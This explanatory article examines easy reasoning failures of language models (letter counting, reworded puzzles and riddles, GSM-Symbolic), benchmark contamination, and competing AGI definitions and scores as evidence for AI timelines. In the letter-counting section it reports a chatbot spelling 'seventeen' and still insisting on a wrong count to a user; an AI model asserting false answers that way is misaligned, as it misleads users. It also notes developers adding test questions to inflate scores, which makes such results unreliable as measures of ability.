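# Simple reasoning failures in large language models and what they imply about when human-level AI will arrive

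## How language models answer puzzles, and why their easy mistakes matter to forecasters

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. By late 2026 the best models were producing first-rate new mathematics, but they still made occasional mistakes in tasks that most adults can do without training.

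On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI newsletter, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That same week, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues published a set of elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer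 is four, and models from more than one company got it wrong. Such errors are rare in the best models, which answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt.

People draw opposite conclusions from this contrast. Some take the easy mistakes as a sign that human-level AI is far off. When models did badly on the Stroop test, in which a person must name the ink color of a word that spells a different color, TechRadar reported in a headline that the result "could stand in the way of achieving artificial general intelligence" (Allan, 2026, *New study reveals top AI models completely fail*). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly an AI with the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Others think the next model will fix such mistakes, and they can point to SimpleBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models) of more than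 200 everyday and trick questions. Its website used to state that ordinary human reasoning still surpassed the best models. Its makers have since crossed out that statement, although the human score they had relied on, 83.7%, came from only nine people.

These readings lead to different timelines, so a forecaster has to choose between them or find a better one. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some defined level, usually given as a probability distribution over years. Forecasters need to know how a model produces answers before they can judge what a wrong answer is evidence of.

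### Tokens, training and written steps

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, used a list of about 100,000 tokens. The network looks up a long row of learned values for each number, then uses the rows for the whole text so far to compute the probability that each token on the list comes next. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. It repeats these steps thousands of times to produce a long answer.

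Training sets the values inside the network in two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed in existing text and adjust the values so that the network assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The later stage includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a human rater or an automatic check scores them, and the developers adjust the values to make text like the high-scoring answers more likely. For a mathematics problem, the check can simply be whether the final number is right.

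A language model does one pass of computation per token, so it does very little computation for a one-word answer to a hard question. If it writes intermediate steps first, each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so it can build on earlier results. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people say ten cents, and so did GPT-3, a model from 2020. The error is hard to make when the steps are written out. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs five cents.

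At first users had to ask a model to write out intermediate steps. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out these steps before they answer, often in a part of the output that the user does not see. Developers usually let customers set the amount of reasoning, from none to high. The same model, under the same name, can therefore be right at one setting and wrong at another, which is easy to miss when a wrong answer circulates online.

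### Counting the letter r

For a long time the most famous easy mistake was miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The word has three, but in 2024 most models answered two, as *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) records.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which contain one, zero and two r's, or three in total. But the model receives only a number for each piece, and nothing in the number for "berry" shows that it stands for five letters, two of them r. The model has to learn this from its training text, where people seldom mention how words are spelled. It also has to learn the spelling of many different pieces, because a capital letter or a space in front changes the split. The paper counts 22 different tokens across variants of this word.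 *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that if the model has not learned how many r's "str" contains, its count is wrong from the start, however well it can add.

Spelling the word out removes most of the difficulty, because the model can then go through s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y letter by letter and count the r's in the third, eighth and ninth places. The *Primer* of 2024 describes this remedy. ChatGPT with GPT-4 or GPT-4o gave three when asked to list the letters first and then count the r's in the list. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached three without being told to list the letters, but took about 22 seconds.

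Researchers disagree about how much tokenization contributes to models' mistakes with letters, and *CharBench* (2025) reviews the dispute. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested the effect by giving models words as single-letter tokens. The models did no better, and some did worse, so access to the letters is not enough. Tokenization may still be part of the cause, since a model that has rarely seen words in this form may make little use of them.

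Later evidence still suggests that tokens account for a large share of these errors. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight fairly small, publicly downloadable models count the letters in a word. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six tokens or more; with reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens are also longer, which makes their letters harder to count in any case, so a comparison with random strings is more informative. Random strings break into shorter tokens than English words do, about 1.9 characters each against 3.2, so more of their letters are visible to the model. Most tasks used strings and words of matching length. The difference between words and strings was statistically reliable in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the strings were easier in 23 of those.

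Larger commercial models now count letters almost perfectly if they write the letters down. In a test preliminary to their main experiment, Halimeh and colleagues asked six models five counting questions, 100 times each with reasoning off and 100 times with it set to high. Instead of "strawberry", they used "raspberry" and invented words such as "waspbewwy", whose letter counts no model can have memorized. Across all 6,000 calls, accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with it. The researchers also recorded how often each model spelled out the word in its visible answer even with reasoning off.

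| Model | Spelled the word out, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 76.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.4% | 32.6% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 67.8% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two Claude models did no better with reasoning on, because they were already spelling the word out in their replies. GPT-5.4, which mostly answered in one short sentence, counted the w's in "waspbewwy" correctly in none of 100 attempts with reasoning off and in all 100 with it on. The blind spot still existed in 2026, but a few dozen tokens of written work were enough to get around it. All three companies have released stronger models since.

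Spelling out a word does not guarantee a correct count of its letters, however. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spells "seventeen" aloud, letter by letter, and still insists that it has three e's, when it has four. The chatbot had said its underlying model was GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question to a stronger one. The clip is fair evidence about a product that many people use, but it gives forecasters no evidence about the best model of the time, which is the one they would want to know about.

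### When the question is in the training data

Correct answers also need careful interpretation. By late 2025 the leading models answered the plain "strawberry" question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues could still get wrong answers from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini by using misspelled or invented words. They suspect that developers had trained recent models on the famous question. Their evidence is a handful of screenshots chosen because they show failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often the models failed. Their suspicion is still reasonable. Training a model on questions later used to test it is called data contamination.

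Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Developers collect web pages that include the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They also fine-tune models on exercises that resemble the test, and some deliberately add test questions to raise a score. Filters that look for exact copies miss paraphrases and translations.

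The effect can be very large. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have been through pre-training but not the later stages. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one new question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models continued with other questions from the same test, word for word, along with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic stories, in this way. It scored 91% on the benchmark, or 17% if the reproduced questions earn no credit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced under 1%. Neither score measures what the Baidu model can do, because it might have solved some of the reproduced problems without having seen them, and the search counted only complete, exact matches, so it would have missed reworded copies.

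Contamination weakens the optimistic reading of AI timelines more than the pessimistic one. If a new model passes a puzzle that its predecessor failed, it may have gained an ability or just seen the answer in training. Only new questions can distinguish the two, so the invented words used by Halimeh and colleagues are better evidence of ability than any number of correct answers about "strawberry".

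### Sorting the failures

Letter counting is one failure among many. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the research and classifies it by both type of reasoning and type of failure. It covers three types of reasoning: embodied reasoning, which concerns the physical world and action in it; informal reasoning, the intuitive judgment of everyday and social life; and formal reasoning, which follows the explicit rules of logic, mathematics or code. There are also three types of failure. Fundamental failures come from the way the models are built and appear across many tasks. Application-specific limitations belong to one domain in which people expect competence, such as working out what another person believes. Robustness issues occur when a model seems to perform adequately but fails after small changes to the question.

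Forecasters will care most about the label "fundamental", since a fault in the basic design ought to persist as models grow. Song and colleagues apply it to counting. They trace the problem to tokenization, the way models represent position and the make-up of the training data, and conclude that even reasoning models cannot count robustly. Much of their evidence comes from models of 2023 to 2025, and later results count against this conclusion, at least for counting letters. Their diagnosis has held up better, since GPT-5.4 failed on "waspbewwy" every time with reasoning off. But getting the right answer from it did not require redesigning the network. A weakness can be fundamental in this sense and still disappear from the answers users see, so forecasters cannot tell from the label alone how long a failure will last.

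Research on simple puzzles deals mostly with four kinds of failure, which cut across these categories. A model may solve a puzzle in its familiar form but fail once someone changes the names, the numbers or a detail of the wording. It may ignore a condition that the question leaves unstated because any adult would take it for granted. It may carry out a simple procedure correctly for ten steps but fail when the same procedure runs to hundreds. And it may answer the same easy question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Other tests examine whether a model can learn something new. They give it an unfamiliar task without instructions and measure how efficiently it works out what to do.

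## What "human-level" and "general intelligence" mean

A simple reasoning failure, such as miscounting mugs, can matter a great deal to a forecast of human-level AI or not at all, depending on what the forecaster means by "human-level". Researchers have written four kinds of definition: an AI that has the mental range of an educated adult, one that learns new skills as efficiently as people do, one that can do people's jobs, and one that outperforms people at every task. A system could meet one of these definitions while falling well short of another.

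### Four definitions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures this by scoring an AI separately on each of ten mental abilities. It deliberately leaves out physical skills and economic value.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks. Priors are what the system knows at the start, experience is the practice it gets, and generalization difficulty is roughly how far the tasks differ from that practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practice for the same time on tasks that nobody could have prepared them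 for, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Skill alone shows little on this view, because a developer can make a system highly skilled at almost any known task by supplying enough knowledge or practice. The definition doesn't specify a human level, so setting one requires comparing the system with people who had similar priors and practice. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion means only that.

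The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, defines AGI by performance at paid work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition for the spring 2026 round. AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor. A footnote to the same article defines AGI as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This second definition requires higher performance and sets no limit on cost, so anyone who quotes the panel's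 dates needs to check which definition those dates refer to.

AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers when unaided machines will accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). This definition allows no exceptions, whereas LEAP's criteria let a system fail a tenth of the tasks in each job.

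The definitions also differ in whom they compare AI with. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd argues that beating a randomly chosen person is not a very interesting standard, because employers hire specialists. LEAP follows that reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the AI with a single educated adult, but they concede that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every area they test. A college degree doesn't guarantee that, since a tone-deaf professor, for example, would lose a point for musical judgment.

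### The AGI score

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built it over decades using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow ones, such as scanning a scene for a target, at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points out of 100.

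| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognizing letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems without a learned method | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information over a short time | 2 | 4 |
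| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding, searching and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4's total is 8 + 6 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 27%, and GPT-5's is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57%. Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero.

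To test long-term memory, an examiner might give the system a 3,000-word story, then 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then ask about the plot in a new session without letting it use external tools. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains that GPT-5 failed because it stopped learning when its training ended, so it started every session afresh. Developers partly make up for this by giving a model very long texts to read at the start of a task. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they can mislead people about when AGI will arrive. A company that only wants the work done may not care whether the model relies on memory or rereads its notes.

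Many of the points depend on a pass mark. To earn the four points for avoiding invented facts, for example, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts. For other points, the paper describes tasks and gives examples but supplies no fixed set of questions, so the score depends on the grader's judgment, and two careful graders could reach different totals.

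The well-known failures on easy tasks count for little in this scoring system. Working with the letters inside words is worth one point, which GPT-5 earned but GPT-4 did not. Counting the people in a picture is part of "spatial scanning", which is also worth one point, and GPT-5 did not earn it. To earn that point, a system must also trace a path through a maze, find every instance of an object in an image and do several similar tasks.

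GPT-5 is the latest model with a published score. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 figures. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory if it ran inside software that keeps notes for it, but doubted that it would get full marks on every ability. OpenAI has released several stronger models since. The 57% score is therefore for a model from August 2025, and it probably understates what the best systems could do by the end of 2026.

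### Uneven ability and the trouble with averages

GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage. Researchers call such uneven performance "jagged". The word caught on after a 2023 study of management consultants working with GPT-4, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. The study described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that the model helped with some tasks and did badly at others that looked equally hard. People are uneven too, but a person who can prove new theorems can almost always count mugs. A language model's success at a hard task doesn't guarantee that it can do an easy one.

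A total score hides uneven abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% on their own measure with no long-term memory, which would make it like a person with amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten component scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different sum. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, and Fourati argues that general intelligence needs adequate competence in all of them. The proposal uses a family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten marks as fractions of full marks, then

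M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p).

When p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low marks count for more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten marks.

GPT-5's marks are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their arithmetic mean is 0.57, but their geometric mean is zero because one mark is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. The other nine marks multiply to about 0.00726, so the full product becomes 0.00000000726, and its tenth root is 0.15. Using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean therefore lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to 15%, and lowers the score of GPT-4, which has four zeros, from 27% to 0.2%. Fourati reports 16% for GPT-5 because the calculation starts from a total of 58%. The final measure averages M(p) over all values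 of p from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

These numbers depend heavily on the size of the floor, and the test results give no basis for choosing it. With a floor of 1% instead of one millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39%. Fourati points out that 24% is close to the scores of about 10% and 18% that two versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. But the two scales are unrelated, so the closeness could easily be a coincidence.

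The calculation is more useful for showing how much one weakness can matter. Fourati also works out what would happen if memory storage rose from 0 to 30% and nothing else changed. On the scores above, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, and the geometric mean from 15% to 54%. A forecaster who follows the arithmetic mean would see a small step, while one who follows the geometric mean would think most of the gap to GPT-5's arithmetic mean had closed at once. Who is right depends on whether the weak ability holds back the others in practice. Poor memory storage plausibly does in a job that lasts for months, but poor musical judgment doesn't in accounting, so a formula that treats every ability as essential will exaggerate the effect of that weakness on an accountant's work.

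*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes scoring each cognitive ability separately, with no total. The researchers fault earlier efforts, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and for weak comparisons with people. Their own list also has ten entries, among them attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). They would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report the share of people the AI beats on each ability. They consider a system below the human median on even one ability to have a significant weakness. They would test the system with its built-in tools, so software that keeps notes could count toward its memory. This is still a plan, and the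 profiles in the paper are for hypothetical systems. The researchers also find large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### Is there one general ability?

The word "general" has an older meaning in psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single general factor, g, explained the pattern. In a typical set of tests, one factor accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation between people. Psychologists still dispute whether g is a real capacity that causes good results or only a convenient summary of them. Either way, a person's poor result on one test is some evidence of poor results on the rest, which helps explain why a language model's mistake on an easy question looks so damning.

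In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar factor in language models, using benchmarks as the mental tests and models as the test-takers. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half the scores are missing, because developers rarely run old benchmarks on new models and the old models were never tested on the new benchmarks. For the main analysis, Krakauer used the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

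The method, principal component analysis, puts all the benchmarks on a common scale and then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum captured 90% of the variation across the five benchmarks. The general factor was therefore much stronger in these models than in people, partly because newer models are better at everything. After Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the share of variation captured fell to 77%.

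The "fall" in the title comes from splitting the models by release date and repeating the analysis on four of the benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Variation captured by the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the decline as specialization, with reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024, improving more on problems that need a long search for the answer than on tests of recall. That may be right, but the last row rests on four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a statistical test. When the analysis adds models cumulatively instead of separating them by period, the share on the same four benchmarks never drops below 90%. Models had also come close to full marks on several of these tests by then,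 so the small differences that remained can be mostly noise. The evidence that the general factor has weakened is therefore thin, though there is good evidence for a strong one among models up to 2025.

Models could have very uneven abilities even if the factor were very strong. The analysis uses differences between models, so a test that every model fails completely adds nothing to it. No correlation could reveal, for example, that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage. None of the five core benchmarks included counting objects in a photograph, either. The factor can help predict which of two models will do better on another test of the same sort, but it is no reason to expect that a model with excellent science scores will count mugs as well as a person does.

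### One system under four definitions

A system could realistically do most office work well but often miscount the objects in photographs. Khoja and Hiscott compare the vision of an earlier generation of models to that of a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second, long enough to recognize what is in it but not long enough to count.

Under the AI Impacts definition, this system is not human-level. Some workers count things in photographs, and the system does this worse than they do. Because the definition requires success at "every" task, failing at one is enough to rule the system out. Of the four definitions, this one is the most sensitive to simple failures.

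The psychological profile gives no credit for office work as such. If the system had every other ability on the list, miscounting would lose it only the single point for spatial scanning, leaving it at 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for 100%, so strictly the system would not qualify. It would pass the threshold that Khoja, one of their co-authors, uses in his own forecast, which is a score above 95%. Combining the marks for the ten broad abilities with a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one barely changes the result. But Fourati also tries the geometric mean within each ability, where one failed part pulls down the mark for the whole ability. Because the system fails one of the four parts of visual processing, its mark for that ability would fall from 90% to about 3%, and its total to 71%.

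LEAP's criteria require more than "most office work", because the system has to excel in every non-physical occupation. If a system otherwise met that standard at an acceptable cost, miscounting would disqualify it only if some occupation consisted largely of counting things in pictures. The work of a biologist who estimates herd sizes from aerial photographs might come close. In other jobs, the mistakes would fall within the 10% of tasks that the system is allowed to fail, so it would still count as AGI under the panel's definition even if it miscounted the mugs.

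We need more information to judge the system by Chollet's definition. It may have learned office work from an enormous number of examples, in which case its skill is weak evidence of intelligence. Its trouble with counting is also weak evidence against intelligence until somebody measures how much practice it needs to improve. Tests in this tradition give a system unfamiliar tasks, and the results can depend on the harness, the software around the model that gives it the task and stores its notes. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that OpenAI's Astra model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organizers' harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own.

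Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise with a claim that people actually make, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper found that the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the psychological profile and Chollet's definition, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and scored them. The models have also improved a great deal since, so the individual verdicts may be out of date. Forrester, a consultancy, has already declared that AGI is here based on three criteria of its own, though it says Astra meets two of them only narrowly.

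## Answers that change when a puzzle is reworded

A person who can work out how many apples Ann has left after eating two of her seven can also work out how many pears Ben has left after eating two of his nine. The two questions have the same structure, meaning that the same steps solve both. If a language model almost always gets one version of a question right and almost always gets another wrong, its correct answers probably depend on something other than the structure, such as a resemblance to text in its training data.

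The inference is valid only if the versions are equally hard. Larger numbers make arithmetic more error-prone, and an added detail can change how a sensible reader interprets the question. Researchers also have to ask each version many times, because answers vary between attempts. The best-known studies of reworded puzzles differ widely in how well they met these conditions.

### Alice's brother

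Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? He has Alice's M sisters and Alice herself, so the answer is M + 1. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters.

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, on four versions of this question. Most models were right less than 20% of the time, and many never gave a correct answer. They often defended their wrong answers with confident but nonsensical explanations.

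The journal version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), puts more weight on how much accuracy varies between versions of the puzzle. GPT-4o was right 59% of the time on average, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. But GPT-4's success rate was near zero on one version and near 100% on another, with 60 attempts at each, a difference too large to be due to chance. The pattern held whether the researchers asked for careful thought or for only the final number.

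To find out whether the models were misreading the question or adding badly, the researchers kept the first sentence and changed what they asked about the family:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that had scored close to zero on the original puzzle did well on all three control problems, and the large swings in scores mostly disappeared. The models could therefore parse the sentence, keep track of who was a girl and do the sum. The researchers conclude that the models fail to recognize the same problem when its numbers change. But none of the controls requires looking at the family from the brother's side and counting Alice among his sisters, so that step may be the unreliable one. This would explain the low average scores, but not why changing the numbers made such a difference.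 Weaker models sometimes reached the right number by an irrelevant calculation, which works for some values and not others. The better models usually gave correct reasoning with their correct answers, so this kind of luck doesn't explain their swings.

The researchers published the question in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The new model answered all four versions almost perfectly, and did as well when Bob replaced Alice, but it did badly on a similar, unpublished problem that featured both. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the published question had entered its training data. They reproduced this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on examples of the Alice problem. Its scores rose from near zero to high on the versions with Alice or Bob alone, but it still failed the problem with both. Leakage could therefore explain Claude's results, but one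 month is a short time for a question to get into a model's training, so the evidence for it remains circumstantial.

Reasoning models did better but were still unreliable. The researchers tested them on newer problems, including one that replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. DeepSeek-R1 solved 59% of the friends problems and OpenAI's o1-mini 53%, but both models' scores varied widely between versions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved 0.3%, although it scored 94% on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across the friends problem and two harder ones, and their scores varied little. These results are dated, since the models are from early 2025 or before. The researchers also acknowledge that the set of problems is narrow, with only four to six versions of each.

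### Famous puzzles made trivial

Changing a puzzle can also make it easier, which makes a model's failure harder to attribute to the puzzle's difficulty. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) slightly edited each of 97 puzzles that are common on the internet so that the answer became obvious. They call the edited versions "unpuzzles".

One of the originals concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. Can they all end up the same color? They can't, and the proof takes some ingenuity. Dividing the three numbers by three leaves remainders of 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting removes one chameleon from two of the colors and adds two to the third, which lowers all three remainders by one (0 becomes 2). The remainders therefore always differ. But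 if all the chameleons were one color, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder.

The unpuzzle changes the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it did so by working through the remainders, which only the original puzzle requires.

Human graders marked the answers to all 97 pairs. GPT-4o's score fell from 75% on the originals to 20% on the trivial versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 94% to 63%, and that of o3, OpenAI's strongest model in the study, from 88% to 74%. To find out how much of the drop came from familiar wording, the researchers rewrote 64 of the trivial versions in a new setting with the same logic. In one, the chameleons became supporters of three football clubs, and when supporters of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third.

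| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better once the wording no longer matched the famous puzzle, which is good evidence that recall of the original caused some of the errors, though it is harder to say how many. Of o1's 39 wrong answers on the full set, 32 contained assumptions or steps from the original puzzle, and 22 of those were almost entirely the original's solution. Yet the new setting raised o1's score only from 50% to 59%. Perhaps the football version still resembles the chameleon puzzle closely enough to trigger the same solution, or some of the "obvious" questions were less obvious than the researchers intended.

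The other half of the study uses tasks that a program generates at random, so that no model can have seen them: counting words in a paragraph, evaluating and negating logical formulas, solving word problems and planning trips. Most of these test how models perform as a task gets longer. The negation task also varies the names in the formula, but not the logic, by using single letters, words about films or random strings of 20 characters. The scores contradict Malek and colleagues' claim that letters, the usual choice in textbooks, always gave the best results and random strings the worst. On the most complex formulas, o1 fell from 75% with letters to 62% with random strings, but on simpler ones DeepSeek-R1 scored 17% with letters and 90% with random strings.

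A more recent experiment, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea of the unpuzzle to riddles and tests people as well as models. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. The researchers changed the second Friday to Monday, so that the question no longer involves a trick. They made 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles and gave them to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered six questions.

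| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% |
| Average of nine models | 85% | 51% |
| People | 51% | 81% |

Two features of the experiment exaggerate the contrast between the models and the people. First, all the models ran with extended reasoning turned off, and the instructions asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. As with letter counting, writing out the steps might have changed the results. Second, the people seem to have known few of the riddles beforehand. They solved only half of the genuine ones, and the researchers excluded just eight of their 600 answers because the participant already knew the riddle. People who know the cowboy riddle by heart would be a fairer comparison, and they might well blurt out "the horse" too.

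### Arithmetic stories with an extra sentence

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Apple, is probably the most cited study in arguments about rewording. The researchers turned 100 of GSM8K's arithmetic stories into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and tested 25 models. Most scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, which the researchers took as a sign that models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

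The drop was tiny for the strongest models (GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%) and too small to distinguish from luck for many others. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, dropped 5.9 points from its original 88%, but a score of 88% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova and two colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately and found no statistically significant change in 21 of them. Of the other four, three did worse on the new versions and one did better. The combined results for all 25 models gave weak evidence of a decline.

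The new questions were also harder. In the Apple researchers' example template, a story that originally had 62 toys now has between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this story right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. If other templates also use larger numbers than the original questions, arithmetic errors could account for much of that model's drop.

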